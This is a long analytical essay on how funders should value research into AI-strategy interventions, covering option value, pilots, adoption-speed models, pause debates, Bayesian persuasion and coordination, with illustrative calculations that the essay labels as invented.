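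The value of an imperfect study falls once the harm passes 133 units, because its mistakes do more damage. Researchers who are right 80% of the time call a harmful X beneficial in 6% of cases. If the harm is 300 units, these mistakes lose an average of 24 units, leaving 32 of the 56 gained by correctly clearing X. Above about 833 units of harm, the funder should ignore the study and stick with default grants. At 1,000 units, researchers would have to be right about 83% of the time before the funder should act on their approval. So a funder who is already avoiding an intervention because it might be disastrous needs very good evidence to change course, and an ordinary strategy report probably won't provide it.

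### Alignment work that brings deployment forward

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether even its most familiar projects help or harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that work on alignment or security was about 60% likely to look beneficial in 20 to 50 years, if it mattered at all. Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, agreed that such odds were more reasonable for effects of limited scope. For the very long run, he put the odds at "50+ε%", or barely better than even. He is still excited to work on AI safety, though his family's large financial stake in Anthropic gives him an incentive to be.

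The difference between those odds matters a lot for research. If a project would do equal amounts of good or harm and the alternative is to do nothing, then at a 51% chance of good, going ahead has an expected value of only 2% of the amount at stake. Learning for certain whether the project helps or harms would add 49%. At 60%, going ahead is worth 20% and certainty would add 40%.

Karnofsky gave several ways that alignment research could backfire, such as drawing people away from an approach that would have worked or giving developers a false sense of security. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved. He argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and researchers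 have less time for the illegible problems, which leaders would overlook.

Suppose a project removes 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk by solving a legible problem, and each month before deployment lets researchers remove half a point by working on illegible ones. The project does net harm if it brings deployment forward by more than four months. It looks worse the more legible the problem is. If leaders would never deploy until the problem was solved, solving it earlier would bring deployment forward without making the deployed system any safer.

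The argument depends on developers waiting, and there is some evidence that they do. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that it will wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Good safeguards work could therefore end the delay sooner. But this is one company's account of a short delay, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during it.

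Dai also gives a strong counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some legible problems are prerequisites for less legible ones. For example, training current models on human ratings of their answers may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable systems. A commenter on Dai's essay was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the same objection could be used to defend work on making AI more capable, which also does harm partly through other people's decisions to deploy it.

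*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes another way alignment work could do harm. Making AI systems follow instructions more reliably may also make them more useful to malicious people. The paper treats the size of this effect as an empirical question, with the answer depending on the technique, and does not consider the effect sufficient reason to give up on alignment. It recommends looking for methods that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without giving users finer control over a system's behaviour.

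Dai's argument and the misuse argument both imply that whether an intervention helps or harms depends on the project. A funder could get some evidence on this by asking developers which unsolved problems would make them delay a release, and whether the proposed work would also help with problems they would overlook. The answers might be self-serving, but the funder could compare them with what the companies did before past releases.

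### Advocacy for slowing development

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to slow down AI development. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a newer one replaces it. Competition also gives companies an incentive to assign people and AI systems to capabilities work instead of safety.

Leicht makes the strongest case against pause campaigns in *Press Play To Continue*, where he grants, for the sake of argument, that the risks are as serious as the campaigners think. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data center construction. He argues that such a bill could pass only with support from people worried about jobs, the environment and big tech companies, who have more political power than people worried about catastrophe. Politicians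 facing elections would take a domestic victory and postpone the slow work of negotiating a treaty. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, possibly outside the reach of any democratic government. He also expects moderates to condemn the pause to show that they aren't against technology, which would make AI politics worse even if the bill failed.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply by a pause advocate, expects the American national security establishment to oppose a unilateral pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. It considers Leicht's scenario unlikely because campaigners would have to be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to shape it. Leicht answered in the comments that his critic's scenario was just as narrow, since security officials would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular pause during negotiations but unable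 or unwilling to stop it. Neither side can do much to verify these political predictions in advance.

How China would respond is easier to study. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The article puts the gap at about six and a half months, based on when American and Chinese models reached the same test scores. If Chinese developers kept their pace, an American pause of that length would erase the lead.

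ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind American companies if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait longer to learn from it. The article concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead, and that limits on computing power would reduce it but probably not eliminate it.

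This evidence makes a moderate American slowdown look better, but much of Leicht's argument is unaffected, because he worries about a moratorium that drives chips and researchers abroad and ChinaTalk studied milder measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar distinction. The L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes him calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" while arguing that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. A funder could reasonably support a campaign for a moderate slowdown and oppose one for a moratorium.

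The effect of a pause also depends on what happens after it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause delays capabilities by six months and a leading company loses six months of its lead. In the other, the company catches up with where it would have been, so it keeps its lead, but the pause adds little time before the most capable systems arrive. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

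Better estimates may not change policy, though. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If policymakers would always want a larger lead, measuring the current one more accurately won't help them decide whether to slow down.

### Crucial considerations

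Arguments about pausing keep reversing. A pause gives researchers more time, but it may let a less careful country take the lead, unless that country's progress depends on following the leader. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls a series of such reversals a deliberation ladder. Each step is a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort rather than just adjust it. He compares this to a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and discovers that the compass needle has come loose.

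Bostrom's main technological example is funding for nanotechnology. A donor might decide to fund it because it promises better medicine and cleaner energy, then decide against it because it could also produce terrible weapons. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it, which is a reason to fund it. If the responsible people are already ahead, more money only reduces the time to prepare. Yet serious preparation may start only once a large project does, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, so starting early could allow more time to prepare. Bostrom then considers whether superintelligent AI should come first, and whether opposing nanotechnology would alienate the scientists who could make it safer.

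Bostrom thinks these reversals are more common when people try to improve the very long-term future than when they try to live well. Billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results, whereas nobody has much practice steering a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence.

### How many reversals are left

Undiscovered considerations can quickly make an answer unreliable, as a simple model shows. Suppose an analyst correctly works through everything known about an intervention, but n considerations remain undiscovered, and each has an independent probability f of reversing the conclusion about whether it helps or harms. The analyst's answer is right if the number of reversals is even, because each pair cancels out.

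If a is the probability that the answer is right before adding another consideration, the probability afterwards is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f. This multiplies the distance between a and one half by 1 − 2f. Starting from certainty, the probability that today's answer is right after n considerations is

(1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ) / 2.

The second column of the table uses this formula with f = 0.2, and the third shows what the answer is worth to the invented funder when the harm is again 100 units. The last two columns change the assumptions about the considerations. All the numbers are illustrative.

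| Undiscovered considerations | Chance today's answer is right | Value in units | If later considerations matter less | If half of questions are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With one undiscovered consideration, a flawless analysis is only as accurate as the 80% study. With five, its accuracy is just above 54%, the level below which a study is worthless to this funder, and with six it drops below that level.

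These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, and some questions are probably more prone to reversal than others. In the last column, half of all questions are stable, with no reversals left, while on the other half each consideration has a 40% chance of flipping the answer. The average chance of a flip is still 20%, but even with six considerations left, the answer is right 75% of the time and is worth 27.5 units. In this version, a single reversal proves that the question is unstable, and if two considerations then remain, the new answer has only a 52% chance of being right. A funder should therefore worry more about a question whose answer has already reversed several times.

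Ladders like Bostrom's also make reversals look more common than they are, because by definition they include only arguments that reverse the current answer and leave out those that confirm it.

Another reply is that people tend to find the most important considerations first. The fourth column of the table assumes that the next consideration has a 20% chance of flipping the answer, the one after that 10%, with the chance halving each time. The chance that today's answer is right then levels off at just under 70%, however many considerations remain, and the answer stays worth about 20 units.

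Dai's essay provides some evidence against this reply. He thought his argument was simple and obvious in retrospect, and was shocked that after two or three decades of discussion about AI risk, nobody had pointed him to an earlier explicit statement of it. A commenter then cited a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, which the commenter thought already contained the core logic. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work could backfire, includes Dai's argument and says that people already knew about nearly all of these effects. So the field may be finding fewer new considerations than it seems to, although its members can't easily tell how many they are still missing.

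Bostrom advises people to change their expected values less than a new argument seems to justify, because further crucial considerations may follow. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much less. If the known arguments support a credence of 0.95 that X is beneficial, and two more independent considerations each have a 20% chance of flipping the sign, the credence should be 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6², or about 0.66. This is just below the break-even credence of two thirds, so the funder should pick default grants. The calculation assumes that an overlooked consideration is as likely to show that a seemingly harmful intervention is beneficial as to show the reverse. A funder who thinks most ambitious plans go wrong should lower the credence further.

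In the independent version of the model, research adds little value at first. If six considerations are missing, finding one of them raises the value of the analysis from zero to only 0.05 units, while finding the last one raises it from 34 units to 60. A funder who judged a research programme by its first discovery could therefore cancel it long before its conclusions were reliable enough to use.

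## Acting now, waiting or starting small

Most of the earlier calculations ignored what the funder loses while the researchers work. A funder who is unsure about X can wait for an answer, try a small version, or start at full size and stop if the results are bad. Economists call this flexibility a real option, meaning the ability, without the obligation, to commit, expand or stop after learning more.

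OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, sets out three conditions under which waiting can be worthwhile. The decision-maker must be uncertain about the results, the commitment must be at least partly irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn something before a later choice. If any of these is missing, the funder has no reason to wait. A funder who knew that X was beneficial would only lose time by waiting. A funder who could undo X completely and get the money back could start today and undo it if bad news arrived. And if no new evidence was coming, the funder would face the same choice next year with less time left.

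Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, postponing emissions cuts avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible warming. A funder who postpones a licensing campaign keeps the money, but developers may meanwhile publish open-weight models, which no later law can recall. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a forum post, suggests asking how far a later action could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. Waiting may only reduce the benefits, or it may remove the opportunity entirely.

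### Two measures of the value of waiting

The theory began with decisions about land, such as whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what it is worth intact. Arrow and Fisher considered such decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in a paper on irreversible investment the same year. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will be biased towards developing at once, because only preserving the area keeps both choices open. The correction for this bias became known as quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* popularised a related measure from finance, which treats the chance to invest like a financial option.

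The two measures are easy to confuse, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives exact definitions of both. In slightly simplified notation,

quasi-option value = V(wait and learn) − V(wait without learning),

Dixit–Pindyck option value = max{V(act now), V(wait and learn)} − max{V(act now), V(never act)}.

Quasi-option value is how much learning is worth to someone who has already postponed a decision. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone the decision, compared with having to choose now or never.

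Suppose that waiting reveals whether X is beneficial or harmful but shrinks every payoff to a fraction d of what it would be today. With the usual invented payoffs, waiting is worth 170d units if the funder learns the answer and 110d otherwise. The quasi-option value is the difference, 60d, which is the EVPI multiplied by d. The Dixit–Pindyck value compares waiting for the answer with acting now, which is worth 110 units, so it is 170d − 110, or zero if that is negative. At d = 0.8, the quasi-option value is 48 units and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 26. They differ by the 22 units the funder would lose by waiting and learning nothing. At d = 0.6, the quasi-option value is still 36 units, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero and the funder should act now.

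Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, wrote partly to correct an economist who had claimed that quasi-option value could be negative. He had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. The OECD chapter introduces quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delay, but then defines it as the difference between waiting and the better of the two immediate choices, which is close to Dixit and Pindyck's measure. Anyone comparing published estimates has to check which quantity each one measures.

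There are few such estimates. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of giving up a chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay. These results are too few and too different to suggest a typical value for decisions about AI.

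### How much delay the funder can afford

For the invented funder, waiting for a perfect answer has an expected value of 170d units, where d is the share of every option's value that remains after the wait. Scaling up X now has an expected value of 110 units, so waiting is better if d is above about 0.65, which means the funder loses less than about 35% of the value by waiting. The study that is right 80% of the time raises the expected value from 110 units to 144 before any loss from delay, so waiting for it is better if d is above about 0.76.

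The threshold is lower if waiting reduces only the value of X. Suppose the opportunity for a lobbying campaign is closing but default grants will do as much good next year as today. Waiting for a perfect answer is then worth 140d + 30 units, so it beats acting now if d is above 0.57.

Being able to stop makes acting now more attractive. Suppose the funder can scale up X today and will learn for certain whether it is harmful soon enough to limit the loss to 20 units instead of 100. Acting now is worth

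0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 20 = 134 units,

so waiting for a perfect answer is better only if d is above 0.79.

This advantage depends on how reliable the unfavourable evidence is. If the only evidence will be the 80% study, and stopping loses 20 units whether or not X is beneficial, the ability to stop is worth nothing. Even after an unfavourable conclusion, continuing X is worth about 11 units on average, which is better than a certain loss of 20. The funder should start X only if their credence that it is beneficial is above two thirds, but once it is running they should stop only if their credence falls below 27%. A study would have to be right about 87% of the time to lower their credence that far from 70%. A funder who is reassured by a cancellation clause should therefore ask what evidence would justify using it, and whether anyone will produce that evidence in time.

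### When a pilot teaches the answer

The funder could also spend $10 million on a pilot of X now and hold the other $90 million until the results come in. If the pilot reveals whether X helps or harms, this plan is worth 11 + 153d units, which is a tenth of the value of acting now plus nine tenths of the value of waiting for a perfect answer. The pilot is worth more than acting at full scale if d is above 0.65, the same threshold as for waiting.

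With constant returns, a pilot is a mixture of acting now and waiting, so it can be better than both only if it produces information the funder couldn't get by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site contains enough oil. In independent learning, the information comes from separate research, such as when biologists study the medicinal properties of plants without anyone clearing a forest. Fisher and Hanemann agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think independent learning is often more relevant when the main uncertainty is about environmental damage.

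They also point out that the case for starting small depends on how much X must be developed to learn whether it is harmful. Suppose the chance of detecting harm is proportional to the scale of X, so that a pilot with a tenth of the budget has only a 10% chance of detecting it. Starting small is then worth about 11 + 104d units, and it beats acting now only if d is above 0.95. A harmful X would usually pass the pilot, and the funder would then scale it up slightly later than if they had acted now.

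Some effects of an AI intervention are easier to pilot than others. A trial on one model can show whether a training method reduces unwanted behaviour, but not whether the method would also lead companies to deploy models sooner, as Dai feared, because one small grant is unlikely to affect a release date. A licensing rule in one American state could show how long officials take to review a model, but probably not whether a national law would drive developers abroad or how China would respond. A funder could pilot the narrower question cheaply in each case, but would need other evidence about how companies and governments would respond, which often determines whether the intervention helps or harms.

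### Why economists disagree about slowing adoption

The same distinction explains much of the disagreement between two economic models of how fast society should adopt AI when it might be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that adopt it won't be able to switch back.

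Let μ be society's credence that a disaster will happen eventually, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is going to. As time passes without one, the credence falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

As an illustration, if λ is 10% a year, an initial credence of 30% falls to about 14% after ten years without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman make the important assumption that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. They do this for simplicity, but think it reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before adoption is widespread.

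A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

αQ − q > μλη [q/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)Q/(ρ − G)].

Q and q are the quality of the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. The new technology produces αQ in the sector and causes damage δQ after a disaster. η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the output gained now. The right side is the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by the present value of what society would then lose.

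Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, it should start slowly and accelerate once people are fairly confident that there will be no disaster. They also find that, when potential damages are large, faster growth of the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption. As G approaches ρ, the last term in the condition grows without limit, so the best level of adoption falls to zero. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong, and because a short delay loses little when the technology's benefits are growing almost as fast as society discounts them.

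In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about harm only by using AI. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first that AI is harmful equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully or not at all, and even a somewhat pessimistic planner may accept an expected loss in the first period to learn. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner may want to hold back, but a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little. The final version, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, reaches the same general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption.

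An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. In each of two periods, full adoption yields 1 unit of benefit but also does 2 units of damage if AI is harmful. The planner doesn't discount the future. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
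|---|---|---|
| Through use, as in Gans's model | Full | Half |
| In one period, whether or not anyone adopts | Any level | None |

Adoption in the first period breaks even on average, so only learning and irreversibility affect the choice. When people learn through use and can reverse course, full adoption is the quickest way to find out whether the technology is harmful. If they can't reverse course, more adoption makes them more likely to detect harm but also leaves them with more of it, and adopting at half the full level is the best compromise. When people learn only as time passes, they learn nothing from adopting early, and they risk lasting damage if the adoption is irreversible.

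Neither assumption fits every harm from AI. Developers can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it, but they probably can't measure its effects on employment or elections that way. The case for delay is therefore stronger when the main worry is harms like cyberattacks, as long as somebody does the tests. People might learn little about effects on employment or elections during a pause. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. But small experiments may miss harms that become more likely with scale, as the earlier pilot calculation suggests.

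*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Its model also allows for harms that neither a small trial nor waiting would reveal, because people can detect them only after a technology has been in wide use for some time. The paper studies a regulator who wants to control a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

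Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. The cap is the pace the regulator would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen. If the company goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator should welcome the restraint because the company is less cautious than it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. When there are finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had already found that rules without hard limits can do extremely badly when a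 company becomes just optimistic enough to continue but a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

These results concern the form of regulation more than its strictness. A regulator who thinks harm is unlikely, or that people will learn little by waiting, could set a cap so high that it never slows anyone down. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who are central to the argument about pausing. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to regulate AI now, because they might otherwise act too early on poor information or too late to have much effect. Building this capacity creates a real option in the strict sense, since a government can train inspectors and set up reporting systems without committing to a licensing law. A funder unsure about licensing could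 pay for some of this work and lose little if licensing turned out to be a bad idea.

### How forecasts affect the cost of waiting

To estimate d, the funder has to predict how quickly their opportunities will disappear, and forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, an AI system that could take over the programming work at an AI company. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

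These are forecasts of different events. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could, without contradiction, expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI by that definition decades later, so the gap of about 20 years overstates how much the forecasters disagree.

Still, a funder who treated these dates as deadlines would make very different decisions. The table shows d after studies of different lengths, assuming the value of every option falls steadily from its present level in October 2026 to zero at the deadline.

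| Assumed deadline | Six-month study | One-year study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Mid-2030 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Mid-2050 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With a deadline of mid-2028, the funder should wait six months for a perfect answer but not for the 80% study, which is worth the wait only if d is above 0.76. With a deadline of mid-2030, the same is true of a one-year wait. With a deadline of mid-2050, the funder could wait two years for either. The steady decline is an invented assumption, and the real decline might be a sudden drop when a legislature votes or a company releases a model.

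A funder who is unsure of the deadline should average d over the possible dates instead of calculating it from the median date. If mid-2028 and mid-2050 are equally likely, a one-year study has an average d of about 0.69, so a perfect answer is worth waiting for but the 80% study isn't. Using the median date, mid-2039, would give a d of about 0.92 and wrongly suggest that the 80% study is worth waiting for too.

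The deadline also depends on the intervention. An automated coder might make grants for routine safety engineering useless while making a licensing campaign more urgent. The campaign's deadline might be the next session of Congress, whose date is already known. Before paying for a better forecast of when AGI will arrive, the funder should check whether AGI is the event that would close the opportunity, and whether the plausible dates fall on both sides of the threshold for waiting.

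## Research that persuades or coordinates other actors

The calculations so far have valued a study by what its sponsor would do with the answer. Strategy reports usually have other readers too, some of whom control more money than the sponsor. Legislators and AI companies can also take actions that no funder can.

A report can improve the sponsor's own choice (decision value), change what other people choose (persuasion value), or help several people make choices that fit together (coordination value). The sponsor's EVPI caps only the decision value. Suppose the sponsor is the invented funder with its usual $100 million, and a second funder has $500 million, the same credence of 0.7 and the same payoffs per dollar. A perfect answer about X is worth 60 units to the sponsor's own allocation. If the second funder also reads the answer and acts on it, the answer is worth another 300 units. A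 sponsor who cares about the total could sensibly pay several times its own EVPI.

An analyst could set a ceiling on the report's total value by adding up the EVPI of everyone who might act on it, much as health economists multiply the EVPI per patient by the number of patients. This works if each actor's results don't depend on what the others do, but in AI strategy they often do.

### Persuading people of something that may be wrong

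It is tempting to measure a report's influence by the money it moves. Suppose a report persuades another funder to move $100 million from default grants to X. An advocate might credit the report with the 100 units gained if X is beneficial, but the move loses 200 if X is harmful. If c is the probability that X really is beneficial, persuasion is worth

100c − 200(1 − c) = 300c − 200 units.

That is 70 units at a probability of 0.9, 10 at 0.7, and minus 50 at 0.5. Below two thirds the value is negative, so the sponsor would be better off if nobody read the report. The sponsor should also allow for the chance that readers won't change their minds. That chance may be high, since the two groups in the adversarial collaboration were almost as far apart after eight weeks of argument as before.

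The advocate and the reader can disagree about what counts as success, which affects the studies advocates choose to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can manipulate a perfectly rational person by choosing what evidence to gather, even if they have to report every result honestly. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

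An advocate for X could do the same to a funder. Suppose the funder's credence that X is beneficial is 0.5, so it would make default grants without further evidence. The advocate designs a study that always favours X if X is beneficial, and favours it half the time if X is harmful. A favourable result raises the funder's credence to exactly two thirds, the break-even point. The table assumes that an indifferent funder picks X.

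| Study | Chance that the funder picks X | Value to the funder in units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect answer | 50% | 50 |
| The advocate's design | 75% | 0 |

The advocate's study has a 75% chance of moving $100 million, but it is worth nothing to the funder, because no result would lead the funder to expect X to do better than default grants. No honest study could do more for the advocate, because the earlier limit on how often a credence can rise from p to t is 0.5 divided by two thirds, or 75%. An opponent of X could use the same method and, if the funder's credence were 0.7, the best design would get X rejected 90% of the time.

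Real advocates can't set error rates this precisely, but they can choose which industries to compare with AI, and they can choose tests that a harmful intervention would usually pass, such as a very small pilot. A funder can still learn something from such research. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, so an acquittal is conclusive. A report that goes against the advocate's cause is likewise strong evidence, while a favourable one may only just justify the grant. A favourable report also makes an independent check more valuable. The study that is right 80% of the time is worth 20 units to a funder with a credence of 0.5, but 40 units once the advocate's report has raised that credence to two thirds.

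Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a case in which a lobby has no reason to commission a lopsided study. The lobby funds research for a politician who can choose any policy on a scale and wants the socially best one. The lobby's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme. If the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, the lobby should commission a study that reveals everything, and if it is below one half, it should commission nothing. An advocate therefore has more reason to run a lopsided study before a yes-or-no vote on a licensing bill than before a negotiation over how strict the rules should be, although different payoffs could change this.

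### Advocates who leave results out

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal or distort a result once it exists. According to Kamenica (2019), the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then reveals only favorable results, provided the reader can verify them. The reader knows what the sender looked for, so they can suspect that any result left out was unfavorable.

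A funder who doesn't know what the advocate looked for has less protection. Suppose an organisation that both campaigns for X and researches it commissions four independent studies, each right 80% of the time, and publishes one favourable result. A funder with a credence of 0.5 who takes the study at face value will raise it to 0.8 and value X at 140 units. But if X is harmful, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the four studies will favour it. A funder who knew that there were four studies, and that the organisation would always publish one favourable result if it had any, would raise its credence only to about 0.63 and value X at about 89 units, less than default grants.

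Advocates can mislead a funder by publishing only the studies that support their case. A fairly easy remedy is for the funder to ask, before the research begins, for a list of planned studies and a commitment to publish them all. An advocate can still design a lopsided study, but the funder can work out how lopsided it is.

### Helping funders choose the same standard

Coordination doesn't require anyone to learn which option is better. Suppose two funders each have to back one of two standards for auditing AI companies. Each funder gains 100 units if both back the same standard and 40 if they back different ones. They think the standards equally good. If each chooses at random, they match half the time, so each can expect

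0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 units.

A public report that recommends one of the standards can raise this to 100 for each funder, if each funder expects the other to follow it. The report then adds 60 units in total without changing either funder's view of the standards' merits. Perfect information about those merits would be worth nothing, because the standards are equally good. These figures are also invented.

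The gain depends on both funders reading the report. If only one reads it, the other still chooses at random and each expects 70 units. If each has an independent 50% chance of reading and following it, the average rises only to 77.5. A report that people know others have read is therefore worth more than the same text sent separately to each of them. But two funders could also get the full 100 units by phoning each other, so researchers should claim coordination value only where direct coordination would be difficult, for instance among dozens of companies and regulators that don't trust each other.

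Agreement can also make a mistake hard to correct. Suppose one standard turns out to be worse, so that if both funders adopt it, each gets 60 units instead of 100. If one funder privately discovers that the report recommended the worse standard, it still gets 60 by following the report and only 40 by switching alone. It will probably keep following the report unless it can persuade the other funder to switch too.

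### When a public report gets too much weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study this problem with a large group of people who each choose a number. Each wants to be close to the truth and close to everyone else. They all see one public signal, y, and each also has a private one, x. Let α be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of each private signal, and r the weight each person puts on matching the others. In equilibrium, each person chooses

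[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

Someone who cared only about the truth would leave out the factor (1 − r). If r is 0.75 and the two signals are equally precise, people give the public signal a weight of 80%, although its precision alone would justify only 50%. This is rational because the public signal, which everyone has seen, is a better guide to what others will do. But any error in it then affects everyone at once.

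Morris and Shin assume that matching is a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only from accuracy. Making the public signal slightly more precise then does harm if r is above one half and

β/α > 1 / [(2r − 1)(1 − r)].

The right-hand side is never less than 8, so the inequality can hold only if private knowledge is at least eight times as precise as the public signal. Suppose r is 0.75 and private knowledge is 20 times as precise as a new report. With the report's precision set at 1, publishing it raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.0625. If people gave the report only the weight its precision justified, the error would fall to about 0.048. At this value of r, publishing a report is better than publishing nothing only if the report is more than half as precise as each person's private knowledge.

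Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that this makes the paper a case for transparency, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, call his comment an important contribution and describe their original finding as a possibility in principle. Svensson's objection is strong for strategy research, because few readers of a careful report on licensing know eight times as much about the subject as the researchers do. The exceptions might be specialists who give up a well-founded view because everyone else is citing the same report.

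The danger is greater if what matters is the average choice, such as the share of a whole field's budget that goes to licensing, because private errors tend to cancel out in the average and the public error doesn't. With 30 funders whose private errors are independent, and a report as precise as each funder's own knowledge, the best weight on the report is about 3%. Funders would give it 50% even if they had no wish to match each other. The best weight would be higher if the funders had all learned from the same few people. Morris and Shin also point out that people have less reason to gather private information if they expect to follow the public signal.

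Some funders would rather support what others neglect. In Morris and Shin's version of the model where people want to differ from each other, people instead rely too much on their private information. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) covers both the motive to match others and the motive to differ in a more general model. A report for funders who want to avoid duplication might do most good by listing who already funds what.

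### Information that removes a reason to cooperate

Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that other people's behaviour stays fixed. If they learn the same thing and respond, everyone can end up worse off. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an early example involving insurance. Hirshleifer concluded that in an economy where people can only trade what they already have, a community should pay nothing for all its members to learn which future state of the world will occur.

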